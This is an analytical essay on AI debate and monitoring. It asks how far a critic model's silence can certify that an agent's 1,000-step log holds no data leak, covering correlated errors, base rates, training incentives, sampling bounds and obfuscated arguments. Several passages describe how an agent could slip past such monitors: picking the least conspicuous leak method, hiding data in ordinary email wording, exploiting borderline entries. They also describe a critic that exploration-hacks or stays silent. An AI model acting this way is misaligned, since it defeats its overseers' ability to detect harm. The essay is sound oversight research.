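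The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent between runs. Rerunning a debate produces new random numbers and new samples of human opinion, and a majority vote averages out that noise, but the critic's fixed habits are the same in every run. Suppose two critics each have a detection rate of 90%. The first misses any given violation one time in ten, at random, while the second always catches nine kinds of violation and never catches the tenth. If a single flag in three runs is enough to alert the company, the first critic lets through one violation in 1,000. The second still lets through one in ten, and would do so even after 231 runs. Testing each critic once on a set of known violations would not distinguish them, but testing repeatedly on the same set would, because the first critic would miss different violations each time and the second would miss the same ones.

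*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses the corresponding problem for juries. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List object that jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors will not help, because they will all hear about the hair. In their model, jurors' votes are independent only given the evidence, and as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in 5% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time, a single juror is right 77% of the time, and a jury of any size is right at most 95% of the time.

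All copies of the critic see the same log, so if it omits an email that broke the rule, all 231 copies will miss that violation. The copies also share whatever training taught them to overlook, whereas Dietrich and List assume that jurors misread evidence independently. The accuracy of the copies' majority may therefore level off well below the limit set by the evidence.

Using critics from different developers should help, but less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. In a forecasting test on 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77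 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasts may exaggerate the problem, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested a task closer to a critic's, judging whether fixed claims were true. Across 15 models from five families, errors in the written verdicts had a correlation of 0.25. The study also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Using probes reduced the share of false claims on which two overseers wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28. If two critics each missed 10% of violations, they would both miss about 3.3% with a correlation of 0.25, compared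 with 1% if their misses were independent. A second critic is still well worth having, but a calculation that assumed independence would put the remaining risk at about a third of its true value.

Repeating a debate works best when the protocol itself makes the runs differ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has the critic pick parts of the defender's argument at random, with probabilities set by a formula, until a human judges the last part picked. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it, and the defender says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the defender must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from the supposedly supportive ones exposes a lie at least one time in four. A single run that exposes no lie is weak evidence, since a lying defender could survive it three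 times in four, but 17 runs would expose the lie more than 99% of the time.

That figure holds only if the critic picks at random. A trained critic that tended to avoid certain papers would do so in all 17 runs. Picking at random doesn't require knowing which papers the defender has misdescribed, so for an argument this simple, an ordinary program could make the picks without anyone having to trust a trained critic.

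### How base rates change the answer

Suppose the company runs its agent 100,000 times, each run produces a 1,000-step log, and 100 of the logs contain a violation. The critic flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the compliant logs. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for violations that are hard to see, of which the critic flags only 30%.

| | 90% detection | 30% detection |
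|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Compliant runs flagged | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| All flags | 2,088 | 2,028 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Violations among silent runs | 10 | 70 |
| All silent runs | 97,912 | 97,972 |
| Chance that a silent run contains a violation | 1 in 9,791 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Factor by which silence raises the odds of compliance | 9.8 | 1.4 |

Even in the better case, about 22 of every 23 flags are false. A company that treated every flag as a proven violation would wrongly accuse its agent almost 2,000 times. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, checking them all takes about 350 hours and confirms 90 violations. Axelsson (1999) made the classic form of this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting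 factor for a detector of rare events.

The detection rate affects the meaning of silence far more than the false-alarm rate does. If the critic never raised a false alarm, silence at 90% detection would multiply the odds of compliance by 10 instead of 9.8. At 30% detection the factor is only 1.4, slightly less than the theorem guarantees for a single noisy debate. Since 99.9% of all runs were already clean, silence at that detection rate raises the probability that a run is clean only to 99.93%.

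The critic's detection rate is likely to be low for the violations that matter most. An agent that wanted to leak data could choose the method least likely to attract attention. Even without such intent, retraining the agent whenever the critic flags something gradually removes the kinds of violation the critic can detect, so those that remain are increasingly the kinds it misses. The 90% figure would have come from a test set, which can contain only violations that somebody knew how to find or invent.

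Current monitors of AI agents perform worse than the table assumes. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model that judged agents' actions without their context caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs, so its silence would multiply the odds of compliance by only 1.3. For a detector of hijacked agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), only 0.4% of flags would be real if one run in 1,000 were an attack, as in the table. The detector still looks strong by the usual measure, because it ranks a random attacked run above a random clean one 88% of the time.

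A test set with many failures can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be where failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of flags were correct on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. Its main detector catches 63% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so if only one run in 100 failed, just 6% of its flags would be correct. The paper recommends choosing the detector's threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle. A company with few reviewers that follows this advice has to set a threshold that produces fewer flags, which lets more violations through. The runs its critic doesn't flag therefore deserve less trust than unflagged runs at a company with the same critic and more reviewers.

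### Whether training makes the critic honest

Everything so far depends on how often the critic plays the honest strategy, so the objection by Chen and colleagues matters most here. The theorems hold even if the models aren't equally able, but they assume that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues find this assumption particularly concerning because a model may have no incentive to be truthful.

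Supporters of debate can reply that we don't have to assume the critic is truthful, because training rewards it for finding flaws. In the zero-sum game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, a critic facing a false claim has enough compute to run a strategy that wins with probability at least 3/5 against any defender, or with certainty when human answers are fixed. A critic that lets the false claim pass gives up that advantage. The reward would therefore favor exposing errors even if the model had no concern for the truth.

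This answers the objection well for training, because it explains why the critic has an incentive to find flaws while a judge is scoring it. Once the deployment rule takes effect, nobody scores the debates, and the critic has only the habits it learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts that training with a particular protocol does not guarantee that a model will behave exactly as intended, and claims the more modest benefit of rigorous evidence for choosing one training setup over another.

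Training may also fail to find a profitable strategy even when one exists. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* discusses "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies, so that training never reinforces them. Bad luck could have the same effect. If a critic never opened attachments during training, it was never rewarded for what it would have found there, and it will probably not open them in deployment. The reply therefore depends on evidence that training has converged on the honest strategy.

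Training also rewards average performance, which is a problem when violations are rare. If one claim in 1,000 is false, a critic that misses every false claim gets an average reward per debate only a thousandth lower than a perfect critic's. Li and colleagues point out a similar gap in an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, which guarantees that the debaters are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Violations are a small fraction of the company's 100,000 runs, so a critic could be honest on 99.9% of the logs and silent about every leak. The company could fill half the training set with violations, but this would correct the incentive only for the kinds it thought to include. As the defender learns to make fewer false claims, the critic also gets less practice at catching them.

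How well a critic performs after training ends depends partly on the protocol. Prover-estimator debate guarantees that for every dishonest defender, some critic strategy wins, but that strategy may depend on what the defender does. A critic that is no longer being trained cannot develop a new reply to a new deception. In the doubly-efficient protocols, and in the one by Li and colleagues, a single honest strategy works against every defender, so a critic that has truly learned it needs no further training. This is a strong reason to prefer such protocols, though a given critic may not have learned the strategy.

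The easiest way to get two equally able debaters is to use two copies of one model, but then the critic is likely to miss whatever the defender misses. The agent that wrote the log may be a third copy. If it emailed a paraphrased complaint without recognising it as customer data, the critic may not recognise it either. Giving the critic a separate role seems to help somewhat. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They later trained a single model to do both jobs well, so a model can learn to check its own work, but this took deliberate training with outside checks.

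One way to extend the reply beyond training is to keep training the models during deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes this so that debates still have consequences for the models, and argues that it is sufficient in low-stakes settings. A setting where the whole customer database could leak would probably not count as low-stakes, because correcting the critic afterwards would not undo the leak.

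Continued training also needs fresh human judgements, and reviewing silent runs yields very little information for the effort. Suppose the company picked 1,000 silent logs at random and had people read all million entries. The reviewers would find no violations about nine times in ten if the critic detects 90% of violations, and about half the time if it detects only 30%. The company might well still not know which critic it had.

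## Why "no step broke the rule" is hard to certify

Even a critic that the company trusted completely would have difficulty certifying compliance, because "no step broke the rule" joins a claim about each step with a logical AND. It is true only if all 1,000 steps were clean, so a single leak makes it false.

Methods that let a judge check very little usually rely on false claims being false in many places, so that a small sample will probably contain an error. "No step broke the rule" is an AND over every step, so a single violation makes it false, and a small sample can easily miss that step. The theorem on varying human answers, the random-sampling debate of Li and colleagues and the critic-free proofs of Chen and colleagues each include a measure of how sensitive a conclusion is to a few wrong parts. The compliance claim has the worst possible value, or close to it, on all three. None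 of these papers discusses an agent's log, so the figures below for the company's log are calculated from the published definitions.

### Reviewers who sometimes disagree

Suppose the company skips debate and has one person review each entry, and each reviewer passes a clean entry 99.9% of the time. All 1,000 entries of a compliant log would pass with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the full human review would reject a compliant log nearly two times in three. The theorem on varying human answers assumes that the full procedure is right at least two thirds of the time. To meet that condition here, reviewers could wrongly object to at most about one clean entry in 2,500.

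*K* in that theorem measures how strongly the final verdict reacts to a small shift in human opinion. If everyone agrees that every entry is clean, the verdict is certainly yes. If a small share δ of people then change their minds about each entry, the chance of a yes falls to (1 − δ)^1000. For tiny δ, that is a drop of almost 1,000δ, so *K* is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that *K* never has to grow faster than the number of steps, so an AND is about as sensitive as a procedure of its length can be.

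The number of human answers the judge needs to settle a dispute grows with *K*². For *K* = 1,000, that is a million answers without the constant factor, and about 20 trillion with the constants as printed. Reading the whole log would take people only 1,000 answers.

Tiny misreports compound quickly when every entry must pass. If a log has 1,000 slightly doubtful entries, and 99.8% of people would pass each one, a full review would pass the log only 13.5% of the time. A defender who reports 99.96% for every entry makes that rate appear to be 67%, though each figure is off by only 0.16 percentage points. The judge examines only one of these figures, so the judge's measurement must be precise enough to detect an error that small.

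As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest putting the same question to several people and taking the majority answer. This works well when the entries are clear cases. With three reviewers per entry, each wrong once in a thousand times, a clean entry fails only if at least two of them err, which happens about three times in a million. The full review then passes a compliant log 99.7% of the time. *K* also falls, because a small shift in opinion hardly affects a lopsided vote. For a log on which everyone agrees, it drops from 1,000 to about 35 with three reviewers per entry, and to about 6 with eleven. With eleven reviewers, and ignoring constants, the judge needs around 38 answers, compared with 11,000 for the full review. Debate would therefore save effort in principle, but with the printed constants the judge would still need more than 700 million answers.

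Borderline entries undo much of this. Suppose 52% of people think that one paraphrased complaint was harmless and 48% think it was customer data. A majority vote would need about 3,400 voters to match the 52% view 99% of the time. Nobody knows in advance which entries are borderline, so every entry would need that many. *K* climbs back to about 29, because a shift of two or three points in opinion now overturns the vote. Halving the margin to 51–49 quadruples the number of voters and doubles *K*. At an even split, the majority goes each way half the time however many people vote. The procedure then has no right answer in the theorem's sense, and one such entry is enough to leave the whole log without one. An agent trying to leak data could look for such entries.

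### Sampling down through an argument

In the example about published papers, the protocol of Li and colleagues needed only one round of random picking. The full version works through several levels:

1. The defender answers the question, splits it into *q* sub-claims and gives an answer to each. A combining rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "most of them" or "all of them", must turn these answers into the defender's original answer. If it does not, the defender loses.
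2. The critic calculates how sensitive the combining rule is to errors in those answers. If the result, *ρ*, exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the defender splits that sub-claim in turn.
4. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim picked. The defender wins if the person agrees with the answer it gave.

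The number *ρ* is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the combining rule at the defender's answers. Call a set of answers sensitive if reversing all of them together would reverse the verdict. The critic gives each answer *i* a weight *tᵢ*, and *ρ* is the smallest total weight that still puts at least 1 on every sensitive set:

*ρ* = min Σ *tᵢ*, subject to *tᵢ* ≥ 0 for every answer *i*, and Σ *tᵢ* over the answers in *B* ≥ 1 for every sensitive set *B*

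This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums. Li and colleagues define *ρ* through the dual program, which has the same optimal value. The dual gives each sensitive set *B* a weight *w_B* ≥ 0 and maximises the total weight, provided that the sets containing any one answer have a combined weight of at most 1.

The critic picks answer *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. If the defender's verdict is false, correcting all its wrong answers would reverse the verdict, so the wrong answers form a sensitive set and have a total weight of at least 1. The critic therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. A wrong answer is itself a false claim, so the same argument applies in the next round. After *d* rounds, the person at the end catches the defender with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*).

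In the example about published papers, suppose the defender says that 66 out of 99 support the claim. If at most 49 do, the defender has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 covers every sensitive set, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With many papers and the same two-thirds share, *ρ* approaches 4, which matches the one-in-four chance of exposing a lie with a single pick. If the argument has three such levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 293 runs catch it at least 99% of the time. Each run needs one human judgement, while checking everything at the bottom of the argument would take 99³, or about 970,000.

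If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, reversing any one of those 50 reverses the verdict. Each then needs a weight of 1, and *ρ* is 50. If the limit on *ρ* is, say, 5, the defender loses immediately, even if the count of 50 is accurate. So an honest defender can win only if there is an argument for the truth that does not depend on any single piece of evidence.

The compliance claim does depend on them. When the defender says that all 1,000 entries are clean, each entry alone is a sensitive set, each needs a weight of 1, and *ρ* is 1,000. If the limit on *ρ* is below 1,000, an honest defender of a clean log automatically loses. If the limit is 1,000, the critic picks entries with equal probability and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single leak in each run. Because independent runs often pick the same entry again, a 99% chance of finding the leak would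 take about 4,600 runs and as many human judgements, compared with 1,000 judgements to read the whole log.

Adding levels makes no difference. The defender could split the log into ten stretches of 100 entries, each stretch into ten blocks, and each block into ten entries. *ρ* is then only 10 at each level, but three levels give 10³, which is again 1,000.

The number is tiny for the opposite claim, that some step did break the rule. If the defender says that step 612 was a violation and all the other steps were clean, only reversing the answer about step 612 would reverse the verdict, so *ρ* is 1 and a single run is enough. The same combining rule therefore requires the fewest possible runs to establish a violation and the most to establish that no step broke the rule.

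Li and colleagues regard the limit on *ρ* as a natural restriction. They say one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and collapses if any one judgement changes. Chen and colleagues likewise say that the output of such a computation is not very meaningful. This is persuasive for a research conclusion, where a one-vote majority is weak evidence and a careful author would look for more, but less so for a rule against leaks. The company wants no leaks at any step, because one upload of the customer database does the damage whatever happened at the other 999. Its claim is therefore sensitive to every step, and gathering more evidence of the same kind can hardly make it more robust.

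### Why a better protocol would not help

Li and colleagues prove that no way of choosing entries can improve on the 1-in-1,000 odds if the only way to learn people's judgements is to ask them. Their lower bound treats an honest critic and the judge as one party, the checker, which sees the defender's whole argument and may question the defender without limit. If every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε whatever people answer must ask people at least (1 − 2ε)*ρ*^*d* questions. For the company's log, 99% reliability requires at least 980 questions.

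To prove this for the log, suppose all 1,000 entries are clean and the checker asks *m* questions on average before accepting. However it chooses its questions, there must be some entry that it asks about with probability at most *m*/1,000. Now suppose only that entry is a leak. Until the checker asks about it, everything it sees is the same as before, because a lying defender can give the same answers. With an average of 100 questions, the checker's chance of accepting the false claim therefore differs from its chance of accepting the true one by at most a tenth.

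The bound counts both the questions the judge asks people and those the critic answers for itself. In the protocol where the critic names one wrong step, the judge needs only one human answer, but the critic has already predicted the human answer for all 1,000 entries. Those predictions count as questions, so the protocol is consistent with the bound.

The proof depends on modelling human judgement as a black box whose answer about one entry gives no information about the next. A real log has more structure. If 950 of the 1,000 steps were database reads that could not have sent anything anywhere, the AND would effectively cover only the remaining 50, and *ρ* would be 50. The company would need a way to be sure about the 950, such as a program that confirms each step's type. Li and colleagues see opening the black box as one of the few ways past their bound, but they find it implausible that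 the classical methods for doing so can work on human judgement, because that would be like reading the code that a person runs.

### Proofs without a critic

Comparing debate with those classical methods shows why it uses a second model. The classical methods need only one prover because they turn the computation into algebra. If 1 stands for "clean" and 0 for "not clean", "A and B" becomes the product A × B, and a statement about 1,000 entries becomes a statement about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so if one entry is false, the prover's polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. The judge can then detect the error by testing one random point. The compliance claim needs this kind of check because a single violation makes it false.

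But the random point is almost never a 0 or a 1, and it does not correspond to any entry in the log. A program that has been converted to a formula can still be evaluated there. A person can say whether the spreadsheet at step 612 contained customer data, but cannot answer that question for a point partway between two log entries.

A proof method *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved may consult the same black box. The algebraic method does not, because it has to look inside the computation. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute for the view that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, since the judge's main resource is human judgement. Debate does relativise. A critic replaces the algebra by pointing to the bad entry, so the judge only has to ask a person about an entry that exists.

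Without the algebra, the impossibility result that Chen and colleagues cite applies to a single prover. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that consult a random oracle, a black box that gives each question its own random answer and repeats that answer if asked again. It shows that for some computations that use *t* oracle answers, a judge facing a single prover must ask a number of questions proportional to *t*. This holds even with several rounds of conversation, and even if a cheating prover is assumed to have only realistic computing power.

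The paper's cheating prover defends a claim that was true until one oracle answer was changed. It runs the honest prover's program but supplies the old answer whenever the program asks for the changed one. The resulting proof is identical to the proof of the true claim, so a judge can tell the difference only by asking the oracle about the changed answer. In the same way, a defender of the log could submit exactly the proof it would have written if step 612 had been clean. The paper's inequality implies that, in its first test problem, if the computation uses 1,000 oracle answers and a judge who never rejects a true claim asks only ten questions, some cheat fools that judge at least 81% of the time.

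The answer to that test problem depends on whether the number of ones among the oracle's answers is odd or even. The second problem is closer to compliance. In it, a candidate solution is valid only if all *t* oracle answers about it are 0, which is an AND, and the prover claims that a valid solution exists. Barbara and colleagues prove that the judge again needs on the order of *t* questions, and that the proof cannot be much shorter than the solution even if the judge may ask far more than *t* questions.

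The result should be applied with caution, mainly because people are not random oracles. It rules out a method that works for every computation and every black box, but a particular company's reviewers might be predictable enough for a judge to exploit. However, a judge who assumes that step 612 resembles the steps around it relies on a pattern that a deliberate leak would break.

### What one prover can still show

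Chen and colleagues accept the impossibility and look for cases that it does not cover. In the more practical of the two that they find, the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. Their shortest protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation, writes down every question and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint lets the prover reveal any single line later, but makes it infeasible to change one.
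2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. This part involves no black box, so known techniques work.
3. The judge picks 2/ε lines at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to people. One wrong line is enough to reject.

If more than a share ε of the list is wrong, the chance that the sample misses every wrong line is at most 1/e², or about 14%. If ε or less is wrong, robustness ensures that the output is still right. Chen and colleagues put the total chance of accepting a false claim at no more than one half, and repetition reduces it. This guarantee holds against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against unlimited provers, but these give the judge more to read, and more questions to ask if some questions depend on earlier answers.

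Li and colleagues show that if a combining rule is ε-robust, *ρ* can't exceed roughly 1/ε. For example, when two thirds of many papers support a claim, about a sixth of all the answers can be wrong before the verdict changes, so 1/ε is 6. *ρ* is only 4 because the critic ignores the papers the defender already concedes and picks from the rest.

For the company's log, ε has to be below one in 1,000 because one wrong answer changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues remark that robustness holds vacuously at this level because it allows for no wrong answers. The protocol would then require more than 2,000 human answers about a log with 1,000 entries.

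Majority voting helped a great deal with *K* but helps little here. With eleven reviewers per entry there are 11,000 answers, but six false ones about step 612 are still enough to overturn the verdict. The tolerable share of errors is therefore five in 11,000, which makes 2/ε equal to 4,400 answers. That is fewer than the 11,000 in a full eleven-person review but more than reading every entry once would take. The two measures differ because voting protects against scattered, accidental mistakes, while a lying prover can concentrate its false answers on one step.

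The other case is an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. This case needs no robustness, so it would cover an AND, and the spreading trick works again. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, has the prover reveal both polynomials' values there, and asks the oracle a single question to check whether they match. If the two sides of that comparison have degree 10,000 and even one recorded answer is false, they agree at no more than 10,000 points. A typical cryptographic setting has at least 2^128 points, so the judge's chance of missing the lie is negligible.

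A database can answer a question about a random algebraic point, although no reviewer can. Chen and colleagues point out that any table of ones and zeros extends to a low-degree polynomial in a standard way, and they give the web as an example. The company could in principle treat its list of approved outside addresses this way, if somebody it trusts computes the extended values. The method would still not cover whether a paraphrase counts as customer data. Chen and colleagues call the result a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If a model replaced the reviewers, the proof would certify what the model would have answered, and the company would need separate evidence that people agree with it. It is also an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for the first protocol, and Chen and colleagues recommend experiments to find out.

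### Cheaper claims

A company that can't check enough entries to certify "no violations" can certify "few violations" by checking far fewer. The table shows how many randomly chosen entries people would have to check to have at least a 99% chance of finding a violation if the claim were false. It assumes that the reviewers judge each entry correctly and that the defender cannot influence which entries are chosen.

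| Claim | Log of 1,000 entries | Log of 1,000,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of entries are violations | 43 | 44 |
| At most 1% | 341 | 459 |
| At most 0.1% | 900 | 4,588 |
| None | 990 | 990,000 |

When the log gets a thousand times longer, the work grows slowly or hardly at all for the first three claims, but in proportion for the last. This slower growth is the saving that debate's supporters hope for, and the company can get it without a critic, but only for a claim that tolerates exceptions. "At most 1%" allows up to ten leaks in the short log and 10,000 in the long one.

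The value of such a claim depends on how much harm one step can do. If the company's systems prevented any single step from sending more than 20 customer records, ten bad steps could leak at most 200. If one step can export the whole database, the 1% claim gives almost no information about the risk that matters. A limit on what each step may do, enforced when the agent acts, can therefore make a weak statistical claim useful. Sampling is also a good way to estimate whether reviewers would find many entries doubtful. The company might certify that at most 1% of the steps were doubtful, and have people read every step in some small, dangerous category, such as bulk exports.

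Certifying that there were no violations requires checking every entry, which a critic model can do in place of people. Li and colleagues note that the doubly-efficient protocol could reduce the human answers in their own setting to one, but the total work would then be proportional to *q*^*d*, the number of sub-claims at the bottom of the argument. In the company's case *q*^*d* is 1,000, which a language model can easily read, and even a million entries would be manageable. The log's being an AND is therefore only a small disadvantage, as long as the critic reads every entry and recognises any violation. The sampling protocol doesn't depend on the critic's skill in this way, but for an AND it requires more human judgement than a full review.

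Li and colleagues consider total work of *q*^*d* infeasible in most cases, because the arguments they have in mind have more than logarithmic depth. If a defender splits its claim into 99 parts and repeats this with each part for ten levels, the bottom level has about 10^20 statements. No critic can read them all, and if each claim requires all of its parts to be true, one false statement at the bottom makes the conclusion false.

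## Arguments whose flaws neither debater can find

A critic can refute an enormous argument without reading all of it if it knows which part to challenge. In the prime-counting game, the critic had counted the primes itself, so it could always point to the half with the wrong total. Debates between people have shown that a critic can be sure an argument is wrong without knowing which part to challenge.

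### The 2020 debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problem themselves. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

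The researchers repeatedly changed the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and picked one disputed claim for the next round. When dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant, the researchers let the opponent question one of their teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

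Even after every change, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated argument* problem, and as far as they could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they studied. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, according to a reply to a reader's question. The evidence therefore comes from a small group of debaters, and another group might have done better.

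A liar can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false statement F, the liar picks another statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second claim, and otherwise it is the first. The liar then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Each is equally likely to be the false one, so a small random check will probably miss it.

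### An easy question with hard parts

Barnes and Christiano work through an example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, and splits this claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The dishonest debater chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side.

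The critic knows that at least one of the two claims is false. To identify which, at this and every later split, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers of this kind. One quick test answered the original question, but neither debater can in practice answer the questions it has been split into.

The critic could instead give the judge a proof that the quick test works. The liar can reply that some step of this proof must be wrong, without saying which, just as the critic said about the liar's argument. If the judge checks a few steps of each, the honest proof passes every time and the dishonest argument passes almost every time.

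Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. An honest debater could explain that an error in a short proof would be easy to find, so failing to find one is informative, but failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 means very little. They could not find a similar difference between the honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates, because the honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two partly developed examples, each honest argument already had around 30 statements, though less than half of it was written out. Where the judge had to decide, the largest disagreement was between a probability of nearly 100% and one of 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably an unreasonable requirement.

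They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### A suspicion without a step

Obfuscation is a particular problem for a system that reports flags. Suppose the company has planted a fictitious customer in a database that only the agent can read, and this customer starts to receive advertising. The critic can be nearly certain that one of the 1,000 steps leaked data. But the entry for each step looks harmless, perhaps because the agent hid the details in the wording of an ordinary email.

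If a protocol records only step numbers, a critic can't accurately report a well-founded suspicion without knowing which step is flawed. If the critic must name a step anyway, it has to guess, and it will usually raise a false alarm about a clean entry and lose. If it is allowed to stay silent and does, it raises no flag, and the company will read its silence as a good sign.

If the company let the critic object to the log as a whole, a dishonest or overcautious critic could make the same objection to every clean log, and the judge would have no specific entry to check. Such an objection can never become proof the way a flag on step 612 can.

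An argument about a log of 1,000 entries is hard to obfuscate if a model can read and understand the log, because the critic can evaluate each entry in turn. The problem becomes serious when a single entry takes a lot of work to judge. For example, an entry might record a large change to the code of the company's email system, and the debaters would have to determine whether the new code could ever send customer data outside the company.

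### Writing the whole argument down

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the defender write out every step, which lets the critic find the first wrong one. For example, a defender who falsely claimed that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor. There are too many to list, so the defender could not complete the argument.

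A reader suggested much the same rule to Barnes and Christiano, in which each debater writes a full argument at the start and the opponent may quote from it. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it covers only questions whose full argument is short enough to write out. Much expert knowledge cannot be written out that briefly. A physicist may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer because a certain approach has worked on many similar problems, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

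For a large code change, the difference in effort is considerable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a possible debate that does not require the full argument. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The defender traces the function's steps, and the critic challenges one that calls a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number and decides the debate without reading the code.

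Under the doubly-efficient rules, the defender would first have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the change had 20,000 lines and each line needed ten statements, the defender would write 200,000 statements. The critic would have to examine all of them, but the judge would still need to check only one.

### Making the defender find the error

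*Prover-estimator debate* is an attempt to keep the short debate without letting obfuscation win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published it in 2025. The critic no longer has to say where the flaw is. It gives probabilities, and the defender has to show where they are wrong:

1. The defender says whether the original claim is true, and the critic gives a probability that it is.
2. The defender splits the claim into *q* sub-claims. The critic gives a probability for each, which may depend on the answers to the ones before it.
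3. The protocol draws an answer to each sub-claim at random using the critic's probabilities, and combines the answers into a verdict on the claim. If the critic has been consistent, this verdict will come out true about as often as the critic's earlier probability implied.
4. The defender has said whether that earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. It gains points if the verdict differs from the probability in the direction it named, and loses points if the difference goes the other way.
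5. The defender picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that sub-claim with higher stakes.
6. After *d* splits, a person judges the last statement, and the protocol scores the critic's probability for that statement against the person's answer.

As in other debates, the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the defender claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges, with the factor equally likely to be in any of them. The defender says that all ten ranges are empty, but the critic knows that exactly one contains the factor. The critic gives each range a 90% chance of being empty and correlates the random draws so that exactly one range contains the factor every time. The verdict on the original claim is then always "false", as the critic said at the start.

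The defender now has to challenge one of the 90% figures. If it says the figure for the third range is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the range is empty and loses 0.9 when it is not, before the stakes are applied. The range is empty nine times in ten, so the defender's average gain is zero. Saying the figure is too high does no better. To gain on average, the defender would need to know something about where the factor is. In the older form of debate, the critic lost because it couldn't find the flaw, and the defender fails to gain here for the same reason.

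This also lets the critic express a suspicion without pointing to a particular step. In the planted-customer case, the critic could put the probability that the log is clean near zero while giving each of the 1,000 entries a 99.9% chance of being harmless.

### Stability

A dishonest critic could use the same freedom against an honest defender. Suppose the log is clean, but the critic claims there is an 80% chance that it contains a leak. The critic can stay consistent by giving each entry a 0.08% chance of being the leak. The defender can challenge only one entry at a time, and gains almost nothing by exposing an error of 0.08 percentage points.

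The protocol therefore works for honest defenders only if small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole. The 2025 version expressed this condition as *(ε, ρ)-stability*. If the probability of every sub-claim changed by less than ε, whatever the answers to the earlier sub-claims, the probability of the verdict had to change by less than ρε, with ρ below 1 so that errors shrank.

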